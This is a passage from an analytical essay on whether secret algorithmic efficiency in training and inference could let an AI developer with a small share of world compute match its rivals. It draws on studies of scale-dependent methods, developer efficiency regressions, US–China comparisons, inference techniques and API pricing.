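If this account is right, efficiency gains come mostly in occasional large jumps. Spread evenly over 2017 to 2023, the "other changes" come to about 17% a year, so in most years a rival using the previous year's architecture would have been only slightly behind. But a rival that had missed the Transformer would have been behind by a factor of 77 at 2017 levels of compute, and by more as training runs grew. The formula m = g^L averages over these differences, so it gives a one-year lag the same value whether or not that year included a breakthrough.

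The historical rate of software progress can also overstate how much efficiency a rival loses by lagging. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a developer trained a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, with more compute each time and no new ideas, its efficiency would appear to grow about 63% a year relative to LSTMs. But its advantage over an ordinary Transformer would stay at 2x (treating the mixture-of-experts gain as fixed). Every serious rival already has the Transformer, so only the second comparison is relevant to a private advantage. Some of the historical rate comes from growth in compute, and a rival doesn't lose that part by adopting new methods late.

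### Who can afford the largest run

Suppose one developer has a secret method that improves on its rivals' methods as the Transformer improved on the LSTM, but its largest training run is a tenth the size of theirs. If the method's efficiency gain were the same at every scale, a 10x gain would bring the developer level with its rivals. But if the gain grows with scale, a method worth 10x in the developer's own run would be worth 24x in the rivals' larger runs. The developer would then need a bigger discovery to draw level, and it would have more to lose if the secret got out.

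A developer with a tenth of the world's chips is probably not in this position, however. That depends mainly on how its largest training run compares with its rivals' largest runs, and very little on the world's total number of chips. Dylan Patel's estimates imply that the main training run for Mythos used about a tenth of the capacity Anthropic had at the start of 2026. Epoch AI noted that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 while companies kept building data centres, which left more compute available relative to the size of a training run. It expected training runs to start growing again, though perhaps not for long. A developer with a tenth or an eighth of the world's chips could still do the largest training run in the world if it chose to use its compute that way. Scale dependence would then help it, because a rival that learned its methods but trained at a smaller scale would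 gain less from them.

It's less clear how far this applies to the methods behind recent models. Forethought thinks that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which produced the reasoning models, is probably scale-dependent too. A model learns this way by repeating what worked, so it has to succeed some of the time, and small models often don't. Several studies found that small models stop improving much earlier than large ones. But nobody has measured f(C) for reinforcement learning as Gundlach and colleagues did for the Transformer, and Forethought calls the evidence only suggestive.

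### How much compute a discovery takes

A method that works best in huge training runs can take little compute to discover, and the Transformer is the clearest example. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, added up the compute for every model in the original Transformer paper and got about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. The Transformer researchers trained each model on one machine with eight chips, whose combined peak speed was less than a tenth of a single H100's. At full speed, one H100 could train all the models in about half a day.

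Barnett, who works at MIRI, examined 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 to estimate how many researchers could have found under a legal limit on compute. A cap equal to GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100s. A quarter needed almost no total compute because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, which researchers could check without training a full model. Some of these still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for splitting a model's training across many chips, needed hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

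Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone would probably not slow software progress dramatically, and that American export controls probably won't slow it much in rival countries either. If anything, this exercise overstates the effect of caps, since researchers under a cap would economise, for example by running smaller tests, stopping unpromising ones early or letting the hardware run for longer.

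But the catalogue counts only the experiments reported in the paper that introduced each method. It leaves out failed ideas, early exploration and most later tests of whether a method still helps in a large model. It also leaves out secret methods at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which matter most for a private advantage. A developer can't know in advance which experiments will succeed, so the compute used for the published successes is a poor guide to how much compute it needs.

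The compute needed to develop algorithmic innovations is also rising. Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the total used in experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett estimates that if the trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s. That many H100s would be less than 0.1% of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025, so a leading developer could run hundreds of such projects at once, while even one would be a serious commitment for a small company.

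### Ideas that look bad in small tests

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), from a group at the University of Chicago, makes the opposite case. It divides innovations into compute-independent advances, which help about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent advances, which help little, or even do harm, until the model is large. It classes the Transformer, mixture-of-experts models and several ways of making attention more efficient as compute-dependent. The Transformer's gain is estimated at 20x to 50x, based on the original translation experiments.

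They then tested some of these ideas with nanoGPT, a simple open-source program for training small language models. Three compute-independent advances together gave a gain of up to 3.5x. One of the three, FlashAttention, makes the hardware faster without changing the calculation, so any gain from it was in time rather than FLOP. The compute-dependent advances made the smaller models worse and matched the baseline only as the models got bigger. This fits the theory, but the researchers never reached the scale at which those methods are supposed to beat the baseline.

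Henry Josephson, one of the researchers, drew the stronger conclusion in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of all the gains so far, and that the largest of them needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate. Multi-query attention shows how a developer could overlook such an advance. It saves memory, but when researchers introduced it in 2019, they tested it mainly on small models that had memory to spare. Its value became obvious only once models had grown.

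The 99% is a loose estimate, and Josephson notes that nearly all the compute-dependent advances the group could find were the Transformer and its derivatives. The claim about development is also hard to reconcile with the Transformer's use of eight chips. Sanderson and colleagues say that "compute-dependent" describes where a method's benefits appear, and that researchers may well first spot such a method in a small experiment. Large experiments matter less for finding an idea than for learning that it deserves a very large training run.

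The experiments may not have to be as large as the final run. Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks researchers can extrapolate from smaller ones. Josephson partly agrees but replies that leading laboratories now call an experiment small when it uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. Tests of that size probably show which compute-dependent ideas are promising. If so, a university would struggle to run them, but any large American developer could do so easily, even with a modest share of the world's chips.

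### What developers spend on experiments

Companies' budgets suggest that exploration is expensive. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three developers spent on research compute with the cost of the final training runs for the models they released. Two of them, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese companies that had to disclose their finances when they listed their shares.

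| Developer | Spending on research compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

Some of the spending outside the final runs went to synthetic data and to models that the companies never released, rather than to experiments. The final runs' share of computation is also probably higher than their share of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments. Still, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research compute outside its final runs, against roughly $190 million at Z.ai and $110 million at MiniMax, so the gap in exploration is somewhere between 20-fold and 40-fold.

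How much a gap like this slows discovery depends on how well researchers can substitute for chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple equation from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

By this equation, a developer with a tenth of a rival's research compute and equally good researchers makes progress at 35% of the rival's speed (10^−0.45). It would need about 6.6 times as much research labour to keep up. If the rival improves its efficiency threefold a year, the developer with less compute improves its own about 1.5-fold, and would lose a sevenfold private advantage in less than three years even if nothing leaked.

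The exponents are assumptions, and the equation doesn't allow for a hard floor below which some experiments are impossible. But it implies that a leader with two thirds of its closest rival's research compute would be only about 17% slower, which better ideas could plausibly make up for. A leader with a tenth of its rival's compute would have to be nearly three times as productive with the same inputs, every year, to keep its lead from shrinking. So secret efficiency is least believable as a substitute for chips when a developer has much less compute than its direct competitors, and much more believable when its share of the world's compute is small only because the total is so large.

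### Does scarcity make developers more inventive?

One counterargument is that developers with few chips have the strongest reason to use them well. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that a company short of compute may gamble on unusual methods that would save a lot of it. A company with enormous training runs may stick to recipes it trusts, because a failed gamble would waste many times more compute. DeepSeek, whose engineers developed a more memory-efficient form of attention, is the usual example.

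Epoch AI thinks companies with plenty of compute are more likely to find new methods faster, and doubts that efficiency can make up for a tenfold gap in compute. These companies can run more experiments and pay more for researchers, and they produced most of the best-known innovations. Google and OpenAI, for example, developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. The effect of chips can't be separated from the effect of talent in this record, because the same companies had both. But that uncertainty does little to help the case for a leader with less compute, which would have to overcome both advantages.

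Scarcity probably also changes which methods people find. Barnett expects researchers with limited compute to turn to innovations that take less compute to develop and are most useful in smaller systems. Some of these may lose their value as training runs grow. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering the training data helps when compute is limited, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. A method like that would help a developer with few chips compete, but a rival with many chips would have little need for it and would gain little by stealing it.

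Forethought argues that methods that become more valuable with scale get easier to notice as compute grows, because the benefit eventually becomes too big to miss. If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so clearly at today's scale that a researcher wouldn't need much skill to notice. A leader keeping such a method secret should therefore expect the rivals with the largest training runs to be the most likely to find it, and those rivals could also do the most with it.

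## How much more efficient are some developers than others?

Growth rates for the whole field don't measure how far apart two developers are on a given date. Measuring that gap requires test scores and training compute figures for many models from different developers. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) collected these data for 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025 and tried to separate the effect of compute from the effect of each developer's own methods.

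### From a test score to a multiplier

The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. Mertens and colleagues corrected them for lucky guesses and turned each one into log-odds, which for a score of y is the natural logarithm of y/(1 − y). A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a score of 80% has about 1.4. Scores level off as they approach 100%, but log-odds rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, so the researchers could fit a simple regression:

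log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log10(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The period effect captures progress that all developers shared, over three periods of nine to twelve months. The developer effect is a fixed number for each of ten major developers that measures how far its models score above those of small developers with the same compute in the same period. The model effect is whatever remains.

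To turn an effect into a compute multiplier, one asks how much extra compute would have raised the score by the same amount. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to lift a model from 50% to 69%. A developer effect of 0.79 is therefore worth 10x, an effect half that size is worth about 3.2x, and in general

multiplier = 10^(effect / 0.79)

### Ten developers compared

Every major developer was more efficient than the small ones, from 2.3x for DeepSeek to 60.5x for Microsoft and about 61x for Nvidia. The table shows the other published coefficients, converted in the same way. Its last column comes from a separate regression on 61 models, the half of the major developers' models that used the most training compute.

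| Developer | Multiplier over small developers, all models | Relative to OpenAI, all models | Relative to OpenAI, large models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61x | 5.9x | under 0.001x |
| Microsoft | 60.5x | 5.8x | 0.30x |
| 01.AI | 23x | 2.2x | 0.14x |
| xAI | 13x | 1.3x | 1.7x |
| OpenAI | 10x | 1x | 1x |
| Anthropic | 8.7x | 0.83x | 0.57x |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7.0x | 0.67x | 0.04x |
| Google | 6.2x | 0.59x | 0.25x |
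| Meta | 4.8x | 0.45x | 0.03x |
| DeepSeek | 2.3x | 0.22x | 0.24x |

The 60x figure compares Nvidia and Microsoft with small developers, many of them non-profits, so it doesn't measure the lead that secret methods give one large company over another. Among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the ratios are 1.2x to 1.7x across all models and 1.8x to 4x among large ones. Differences of that size could easily change the ranking of companies with similar numbers of chips, but they are well short of the sevenfold advantage that a developer with an eighth of the world's chips would need to match everyone else combined.

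The individual multipliers are also very uncertain. OpenAI's effect is 0.805 with a standard error of 0.692, so a 95% interval for its multiplier runs from about 0.2x to more than 500x. Much of this uncertainty probably comes from the slope of 0.79. OpenAI's models used so much more compute than the small developers' that a slight error in the slope greatly changes OpenAI's multiplier. But such an error would move OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in the same direction, so the ratios between those three are probably more precise than the interval suggests.

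Models from the same developer differ in efficiency more than most developers differ from one another. Among the ten major companies, after adjusting for date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile turned compute into test performance 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. In the full sample, compute explains 32% of the variation in performance and the developer 14%, while 47% remains unexplained. If a company has secret techniques, it evidently applies them unevenly across its models, or the test results reflect a lot besides those techniques.

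Shared progress raised efficiency 7.5x between the first period and the last, or about 3.5x a year, which agrees with mid-range estimates for the field. But the coefficients imply that all of this gain came by the second period, from October 2023 to June 2024, and that there was no shared progress afterwards. Few people who followed the field would accept that. Part of the explanation may be that Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because they couldn't count the compute those models use while reasoning.

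### Compute at the frontier

The strongest evidence against secret efficiency is that compute explains most of the best models' performance. The top scorer in the data was Meta's Llama 2 70B in the first period, with 30.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the last, with 84.6%. GPT-4.5 used roughly 5,000 times as much training compute. Compute contributed +2.9 to the change in log-odds, shared progress +0.7, the switch from Meta's methods to OpenAI's +0.3, and the model effect −1.3, so compute alone would have more than accounted for the improvement. The researchers estimate that compute explains 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's, which they summarise as 80% to 90%. They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without superior access to compute.

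That conclusion may well be right, but the calculation supports it less than it seems to. The 5,000x is growth over time, which every rich developer shared. Two rivals on the same date might differ by 2x or 10x in compute, and a 2x difference in methods is not small by comparison. Starting from Llama 2 also exaggerates the growth, because OpenAI had released GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023.

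The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outsider's estimate. Mertens and colleagues took the parameter and data counts for it and 15 other models from the website LifeArchitect.AI, since the companies hadn't disclosed them. If the compute figure for GPT-4.5 is ten times too high, the model's apparent inefficiency is mostly a data error. The researchers repeated the analysis without these 16 models and still found that compute was the largest source of progress at the top. But the best remaining model of the last period was DeepSeek-V3, so this check can't reveal much about the closed American developers, whose secrets are in question.

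### What else a developer effect contains

The top two companies in the table, Nvidia and Microsoft, are there mainly because of their small models. Nvidia ranks first in the whole sample but last among large models, where Meta, just above it, appears more than 20,000 times as efficient. No real difference in methods is that big. With only 61 models from ten companies, one or two odd results can produce such a gap. The slope also falls from 0.79 to 0.47 among large models, so an advantage in log-odds worth 10x in the full sample would be worth 49x among large models. Microsoft's drop is less extreme but more informative. It goes from nearly six times as efficient as OpenAI in the full sample to less than a third as efficient among large models, so whatever helped its small models so much apparently did little for its large ones.

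Some of that help came from other models. Mertens and colleagues define the "secret sauce" to include teacher models and high-quality datasets, as well as fine-tuning and good engineering. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text written by larger OpenAI models. Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which reached a score of 15% with the least compute of any model in the study, was cut down from a 15-billion-parameter model that also served as its teacher. The study's compute figures leave out the teacher's training. A developer can't get ahead of everyone with a method that requires someone to have already trained a better model.

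Training aimed at particular tests inflates the effects too. When the researchers repeated the exercise with a set of hard mathematics problems, the spread between models from the same developer rose from 41x to 186x, and they suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics. Much of the 186x may therefore reflect which subject developers chose to focus on. The large number of models in the study also provides less evidence than it appears to, because 770 entries on the leaderboard that supplied most of the data were built on only 211 base models.

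xAI ranks as more efficient than OpenAI in both regressions, which contradicts what people in the field believe. Epoch AI thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. Either their reputation for inefficiency is undeserved or the compute estimates are wrong.

The study establishes that compute and timing don't fully explain the differences between developers. The efficiency gaps between the largest American developers appear to be low single-digit multiples, but the data end in March 2025. Because the study assigns each developer one fixed effect for the whole period, it also can't show whether a company became more efficient after a big discovery halfway through.

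### American and Chinese developers in 2026

The more recent evidence comes mostly from comparing the United States with China, whose developers have far fewer chips but release models nearly as good. Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic of the newsletter Exponential View visited 14 Chinese AI and robotics companies and came back with a number. In the Chinese translation of their article, Huxiu's *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026), they estimate that Chinese laboratories get 4 to 7 times as much intelligence from a unit of compute as the original scaling laws would predict. (The Chinese title compares China's AI industry to Toyota overtaking Detroit.)

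Azhar and Petrovic start by comparing hardware. The American AI industry had about three times as much compute as China's in 2023, and nearly eight times as much by early 2026. At the end of 2025, China had about as much as the United States had two years before. Azhar and Petrovic guess that half of it was serving users, which leaves Chinese laboratories with about as much for training as American ones had in mid-2023. If their methods were equally efficient, Chinese models should have been at least two years behind. But DeepSeek put the lag on benchmarks at three to six months, and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put it at eight months.

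Part of that surprise disappears once software progress enters the sum. Suppose that Chinese models match the American models of seven months earlier, and that American compute grows 2.6-fold a year, the rate Li found for the world. American developers had 1/1.75 as much compute seven months ago as they have now. The Chinese developers, with an eighth of the present amount, are doing what took the Americans 8/1.75, or 4.6, times as much. That is within the published range of 4x to 7x. It compares this year's Chinese methods with older American ones, however, and the Americans have improved theirs in the meantime. On the same date,

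private advantage = compute ratio / (compute growth over the lag × software progress over the lag)

If software improves threefold a year, it improves 1.9-fold in seven months, and the Chinese advantage shrinks to 2.4x. If it improves tenfold a year, the advantage shrinks to 1.2x. A country with an eighth of the compute and the same methods would be about 12 months behind at the slower rate and just under 8 months behind at the faster one. The faster rate therefore produces almost exactly the lag that CAISI measured, without any difference in efficiency between the countries.

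The answer depends heavily on the inputs. At threefold progress a year, a three-month lag implies an advantage of 4.8x and a nine-month lag implies 1.7x. The compute ratio is just as uncertain. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a White House report that puts the US share of the world's compute at 74%. *A big lesson of my China visit* (Understanding AI) includes an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry.

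National totals also understate the compute gap between individual developers, because five companies dominate training in the United States while many firms divide a smaller pool in China. Dylan Patel's estimates imply a ratio of 25 to 1 between Anthropic and a typical leading Chinese laboratory. With that ratio, the same formula gives an advantage of 7.5x at threefold progress and 3.7x at tenfold. But the ratio is for total compute. The gap in compute for training one model could be much smaller, and so could the efficiency needed to explain the test scores.

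Benchmarks may also understate the capability gap. A Stanford report earlier in 2026 put Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead of DeepSeek's. But the co-founder of Larridin, a firm that measures AI use, told Osmonbekov that in the companies it tracks, Chinese models handle about 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" and American models keep an advantage on the most complex ones. If those complex tasks are the ones that matter, the lag is longer than the benchmarks suggest and the implied efficiency is lower.

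### Thrift, copying or waste

If some advantage remains after all this, it could have several sources, with very different implications for a developer that hopes to lead through secret algorithms.

Good engineering is certainly one of them. In 2024 DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention, which compresses what a model must keep in memory about the text it has already read. The method cut that memory by more than 93%. Some of the laboratories that Azhar and Petrovic visited accept only changes that improve efficiency by at least 20%. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese developers had simplified attention calculations by an order of magnitude. Most of this work is public, though. DeepSeek published its method, and other Chinese developers adopted it. Any American company can do the same, so the method creates no private advantage.

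American officials and companies put more weight on copying. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of extracting "capabilities worth billions" by training on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. The agencies also said that distillation had let DeepSeek understate its training cost, which it put at $5.6 million. If they are right, the Chinese developers were less efficient than they appeared, because part of the compute behind their models was American.

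Burke's other explanation is that American developers at first wasted compute on an inefficient technique because they had enough to do so, while Chinese developers had to find one that used less. GPT-4.5, with its large negative model effect, may be an example. An advantage over a wasteful rival is real while the waste continues, but it is unusually fragile because the rival may already know how to use less compute and need only a reason to do it.

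Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, attributes the closeness of Chinese models to talent, distillation and loopholes in export controls. If Chinese companies get more American chips than the official figures imply, the estimated compute ratio is too high, and so is the efficiency inferred from it. The paper also describes algorithmic improvements as "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". This is arithmetically odd, because an improvement that doubles the effect of a chip can substitute for a second chip. The paper's stronger, more familiar argument is that more compute allows more experiments, so an advantage in chips should lead to an advantage in methods.

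Anthropic competes with these laboratories and wants tighter export controls, which is a reason to discount its view. But Chinese developers mostly agree with it about the chips. Lin Junyang, speaking at a meeting as technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, called computational scale the most significant disadvantage, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Speakers at the same meeting put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American laboratories within three to five years below 20%.

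Chinese developers may lose access to foreign chips and model outputs, which would test how much their progress depends on their own methods. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to become twelve or more if it loses all access to computing overseas, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) estimated in late November that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months under pressure from chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. If the lag grows well beyond nine months once the foreign chips and outputs are gone, Chinese developers' own methods contributed less than their admirers thought.

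### Could efficiency offset a tenfold gap?

Epoch AI doubts that efficiency alone can offset a tenfold gap in compute, based on the options open to the smaller developer. It could invent better methods, reproduce its rival's, or train on its rival's outputs. Only inventing better methods offers a direct way to overtake, though catching up by the other two would make overtaking easier later. A gain from any of the three narrows the gap only if it helps the smaller developer more than its rival.

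Epoch AI argues that richer developers have an advantage in inventing methods, partly because they pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the gap is still about twofold after adjusting for purchasing power. Reproducing a rival's methods takes time, because even a developer that understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for its own training run, and the rival would keep improving. Large companies also read the papers that small ones publish. Distillation is the clearest advantage for smaller developers, but Epoch AI guesses that it closes only part of a tenfold gap.

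This judgement rests on limited evidence, as its author says, and he doesn't rule out a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models. Epoch AI's argument also doesn't fully apply to a secretive developer. The companies it discusses are mostly followers that publish their methods and often their models, so their discoveries soon help their larger rivals too. A developer that kept its discoveries secret would meet Epoch AI's condition that a gain help one side and not the other. China's record can't rule out such a gain, because its leading developers have seldom tried secrecy.

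That is probably the best case against the tenfold verdict, and history gives it some support. By Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, a developer that had kept the Transformer secret in 2017 would have had far more than a 10x advantage. But secrecy doesn't let the smaller developer run more experiments. It would have to find such a method first, with a tenth of its rival's compute for the search, and then keep its methods ahead of those of a much richer rival. The lead would need to be about two years if efficiency improves threefold a year, or one year if it improves tenfold.

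## What do private improvements in running models add?

Most comparisons between developers focus on training, because outsiders can at least estimate training compute. But if Dylan Patel is right that a leading laboratory uses about 40% of its compute for inference, a developer with a secret way to run models on less compute would free many chips, even if it trained its models exactly as its rivals do.

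### What cheaper inference buys

If a developer halves the compute its model needs for each word of output, the same chips can serve twice as many customers or run twice as many copies of the model to do AI research. Tadepalli measures effective compute as the research labour that a fixed stock of chips supplies, and compares efficiency gains to population growth among automated researchers. In Tadepalli's model, though, extra copies don't help with research tasks that the AI can't perform at all.

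The developer can also let the model think for longer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, Pro and Flash. Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) and Flash uses 13 billion. With a larger thinking budget, Flash did about as well as Pro on reasoning tasks but still did worse on knowledge tests and the hardest agent tasks. Efficient inference can therefore make up for some, but not all, of the disadvantage of using a smaller model.

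Inference has also become a large part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at problems, called rollouts. Each adjustment changes the model, so it has to keep producing new ones. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites measurements in which rollouts took roughly 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, over 90% of the time of a training step. *SortedRL* (2026) puts rollouts at 70% of computing resources for outputs of up to 16,000 tokens.

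If generation takes 70% of the time in a training step, doubling its speed would make the whole step about 1.5 times as fast. The gain could be smaller, because the model often can't be adjusted again until the slowest attempts finish. Still, a developer with a private advantage in inference also has some advantage in training.

### How developers make inference cheaper

To write one token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory and do arithmetic with them. With only one user, it spends most of its time reading. Servers therefore use batching, computing the next token for many users at once so that one reading of the parameters serves them all. Memory limits the batch size because each user's conversation takes up space too.

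A mixture-of-experts model reduces arithmetic by splitting large parts of the network into many "experts" and using a small router to pick a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that training it takes 250 billion operations per token, against 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all of its parameters for every token. The ratio of about 10x should be similar for inference, since training and inference compute both depend mainly on the number of parameters in use. Compared with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the saving was only 1.6x, so the gain depends on which ordinary model is a fair comparison.

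All the experts still have to stay in memory, usually spread over many chips that must exchange data for every token. Zhao and colleagues calculated that this exchange would limit DeepSeek-V3 to 67 tokens per second for each user with the network links they considered. With the much faster links in one of Nvidia's newer systems, the theoretical limit was about 1,200. A rival that copied the design could therefore get far fewer tokens per second from it on worse hardware.

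Long texts create a different problem. When a model writes a token, its attention mechanism compares it with every earlier token. To avoid repeating old calculations, the server stores two sets of numbers, the keys and values, for each earlier token. This store is the attention cache, and it grows with the length of the text. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains how multi-head latent attention shrinks it:

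1. A learned matrix compresses the information about each token into a short vector.
2. The server stores only that vector and a small extra one that encodes the token's position.
3. Other learned matrices turn the short vector back into keys and values for the attention calculation.

Zhao and colleagues give a cache of 70 kilobytes per token for DeepSeek-V3, which is 4.7 times smaller than the Qwen model's 327 and 7.3 times smaller than Llama's 516. Both of those models already used a simpler method of sharing keys and values. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a main cache of 890 bytes per token, 437 times smaller than in DeepSeek's first model. For a text of a million tokens, the cache would take about 70 gigabytes in DeepSeek-V3, most of the memory of an H100, and less than one gigabyte in the newer model. The newer model also uses 8 billion parameters per token when reading and 16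 billion when writing, which suits agents because they read far more than they write.

Developers can also store and process numbers less precisely. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory for each number by three quarters, and recent chips do 4-bit arithmetic faster. This introduces rounding error, which extra training can reduce. In tests on Nvidia's B200 chip, *ReQAT* (2026) found that 4-bit numbers raised throughput (total output per second) 1.8x to 1.9x when both versions fitted in memory. With longer outputs, the 16-bit version had to serve fewer requests at a time, and the 4-bit advantage rose to as much as 3.13x, so larger batches contributed roughly another 1.7x.

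*Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) reports a 2.2x gain from using 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers in large batches, but only a 1.3x gain over 8-bit numbers. In small batches, the same software gave little or no gain. If rivals had already moved to 8 bits, as DeepSeek had by 2024, a developer that secretly moved to 4 bits would be 1.3x ahead in a large-batch test like this one.

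The last method, speculative decoding, uses a small model to draft several tokens and the large model to check them all in one pass. The large model accepts each drafted token with probability

min(1, p_large / p_small)

where p_large and p_small are the probabilities that the two models gave to that token. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and supplies its own token. This rule keeps the probabilities of different outputs exactly as they would be if the large model had written everything itself. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, made a model two to three times faster this way.

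The gain shrinks on a busy server, because checking a bad draft uses capacity that could have served another user's request. *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2026) describes a system at DeepSeek that estimates how likely each drafted token is to pass the check, and checks fewer doubtful ones when the server is busy. With live users and moderate speed targets, it raised throughput by 51% to 52% over the company's previous system, which drafted one token at a time.

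These savings overlap, so together they give less than the factor of several hundred that comes from multiplying the largest ones. Lower precision and a smaller cache both help partly by making room for larger batches, and larger batches use up the spare arithmetic capacity that speculative decoding relies on. The methods are also public, and outsiders can only guess from a leader's prices whether it has better ones.

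### What prices reveal

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, tracked what it cost to reach a given test score between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price on offer at the time. They then dropped any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one, and fitted

log(price of running the test) = constant + b₁ × log-odds of the score + b₂ × date

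so that b₂ shows how fast the price falls when the score stays the same. The price fell 5.3x a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7x on a mathematics test. On a software engineering test it fell 4.7x, but with only 13 data points, the interval ran from a price rise to a 32x fall. They summarise the overall rate as 5x to 10x a year.

Part of a price fall can come from sellers accepting smaller profits. To remove this, the researchers looked at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many companies can offer the same model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Prices for these models fell 4.6x a year on the science test and 4.7x on the mathematics test. The cost of a given amount of hardware performance was also falling by about 30% a year, so the part left for better methods is

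4.6 × 0.7 ≈ 3.2x a year

on the science test, with a 90% interval of 1.5x to 6.8x. The mathematics test gives 3.3x.

This "algorithmic" part includes better training data, distillation and the serving methods above. The 3x figure also depends on counting only the best-value models. With every open-weight model included, the price on the science test fell just 1.2x a year, which is less than the hardware gain alone. The restriction is reasonable, since a sensible buyer would ignore a model that is worse and costs more, but the 3x figure is less certain than it looks. The rate also varied from 1.7x a year for the lowest science scores to 31x for the highest.

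Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the best models became larger and reasoned for longer. Developers used the efficiency gains to make models more capable, and also spent more to run them.

For a leader's secret methods, the main difficulty is that the 3x comes from models that anyone can run. A closed developer's price reveals its costs only to someone who knows its margin:

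cost = price × (1 − margin)

Two developers might both charge $10 for the same amount of output. If one has a margin of 50% and the other 80%, their costs are $5 and $2, so the second has a 2.5x cost advantage that its customers can't see. A leader has little reason to cut its price far below its rivals' just because its costs are lower.

Reported profit margins are too rough to show how much private improvements add. Fortune (2025) describes OpenAI's "compute margin" as the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly dramatically improved its compute profit margins* reports that this margin rose from about 35% in January 2024 to about 70% in October 2025, so the cost per dollar of revenue fell from about 65 cents to 30, a factor of about 2.2. But OpenAI had also negotiated cheaper computing power and added a more expensive subscription,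 so better methods account for only part of the drop. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's gross margin at only around 30%, based on about $4 billion of inference costs and $6 billion of revenue.

More information came out when Anthropic filed to list its shares. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* took the company's margin as an answer to doubts about its business. A high margin could come from secret ways to cut costs or from customers who will pay a lot for the best model, and we can't tell these apart from a single company-wide percentage.

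### Why the gains don't multiply

Suppose a developer has a 3x advantage in training and a 4x advantage in inference. It doesn't have a 12x advantage overall, because a chip that is training a model isn't serving users at the same moment. If w_T and w_I are the shares of compute that go to training and inference, and m_T and m_I are the two multipliers, then the overall gain for the same mix of work is

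1 / (w_T/m_T + w_I/m_I)

With compute split evenly between training and inference, the overall gain is about 3.4x. If only inference improves, by 4x, the same work needs 50% + 12.5% = 62.5% of the original compute, an overall gain of 1.6x. Even if inference needed no compute, the overall gain would be only 2x, because training would still need as much as before. For a developer with an eighth of the world's chips, a private gain of 1.6x raises its effective share from 12.5% to about 19%, and a gain of 2x raises it to 22%. Rollouts should count as inference in this calculation, so a developer that does a lot of reinforcement learning gains more.

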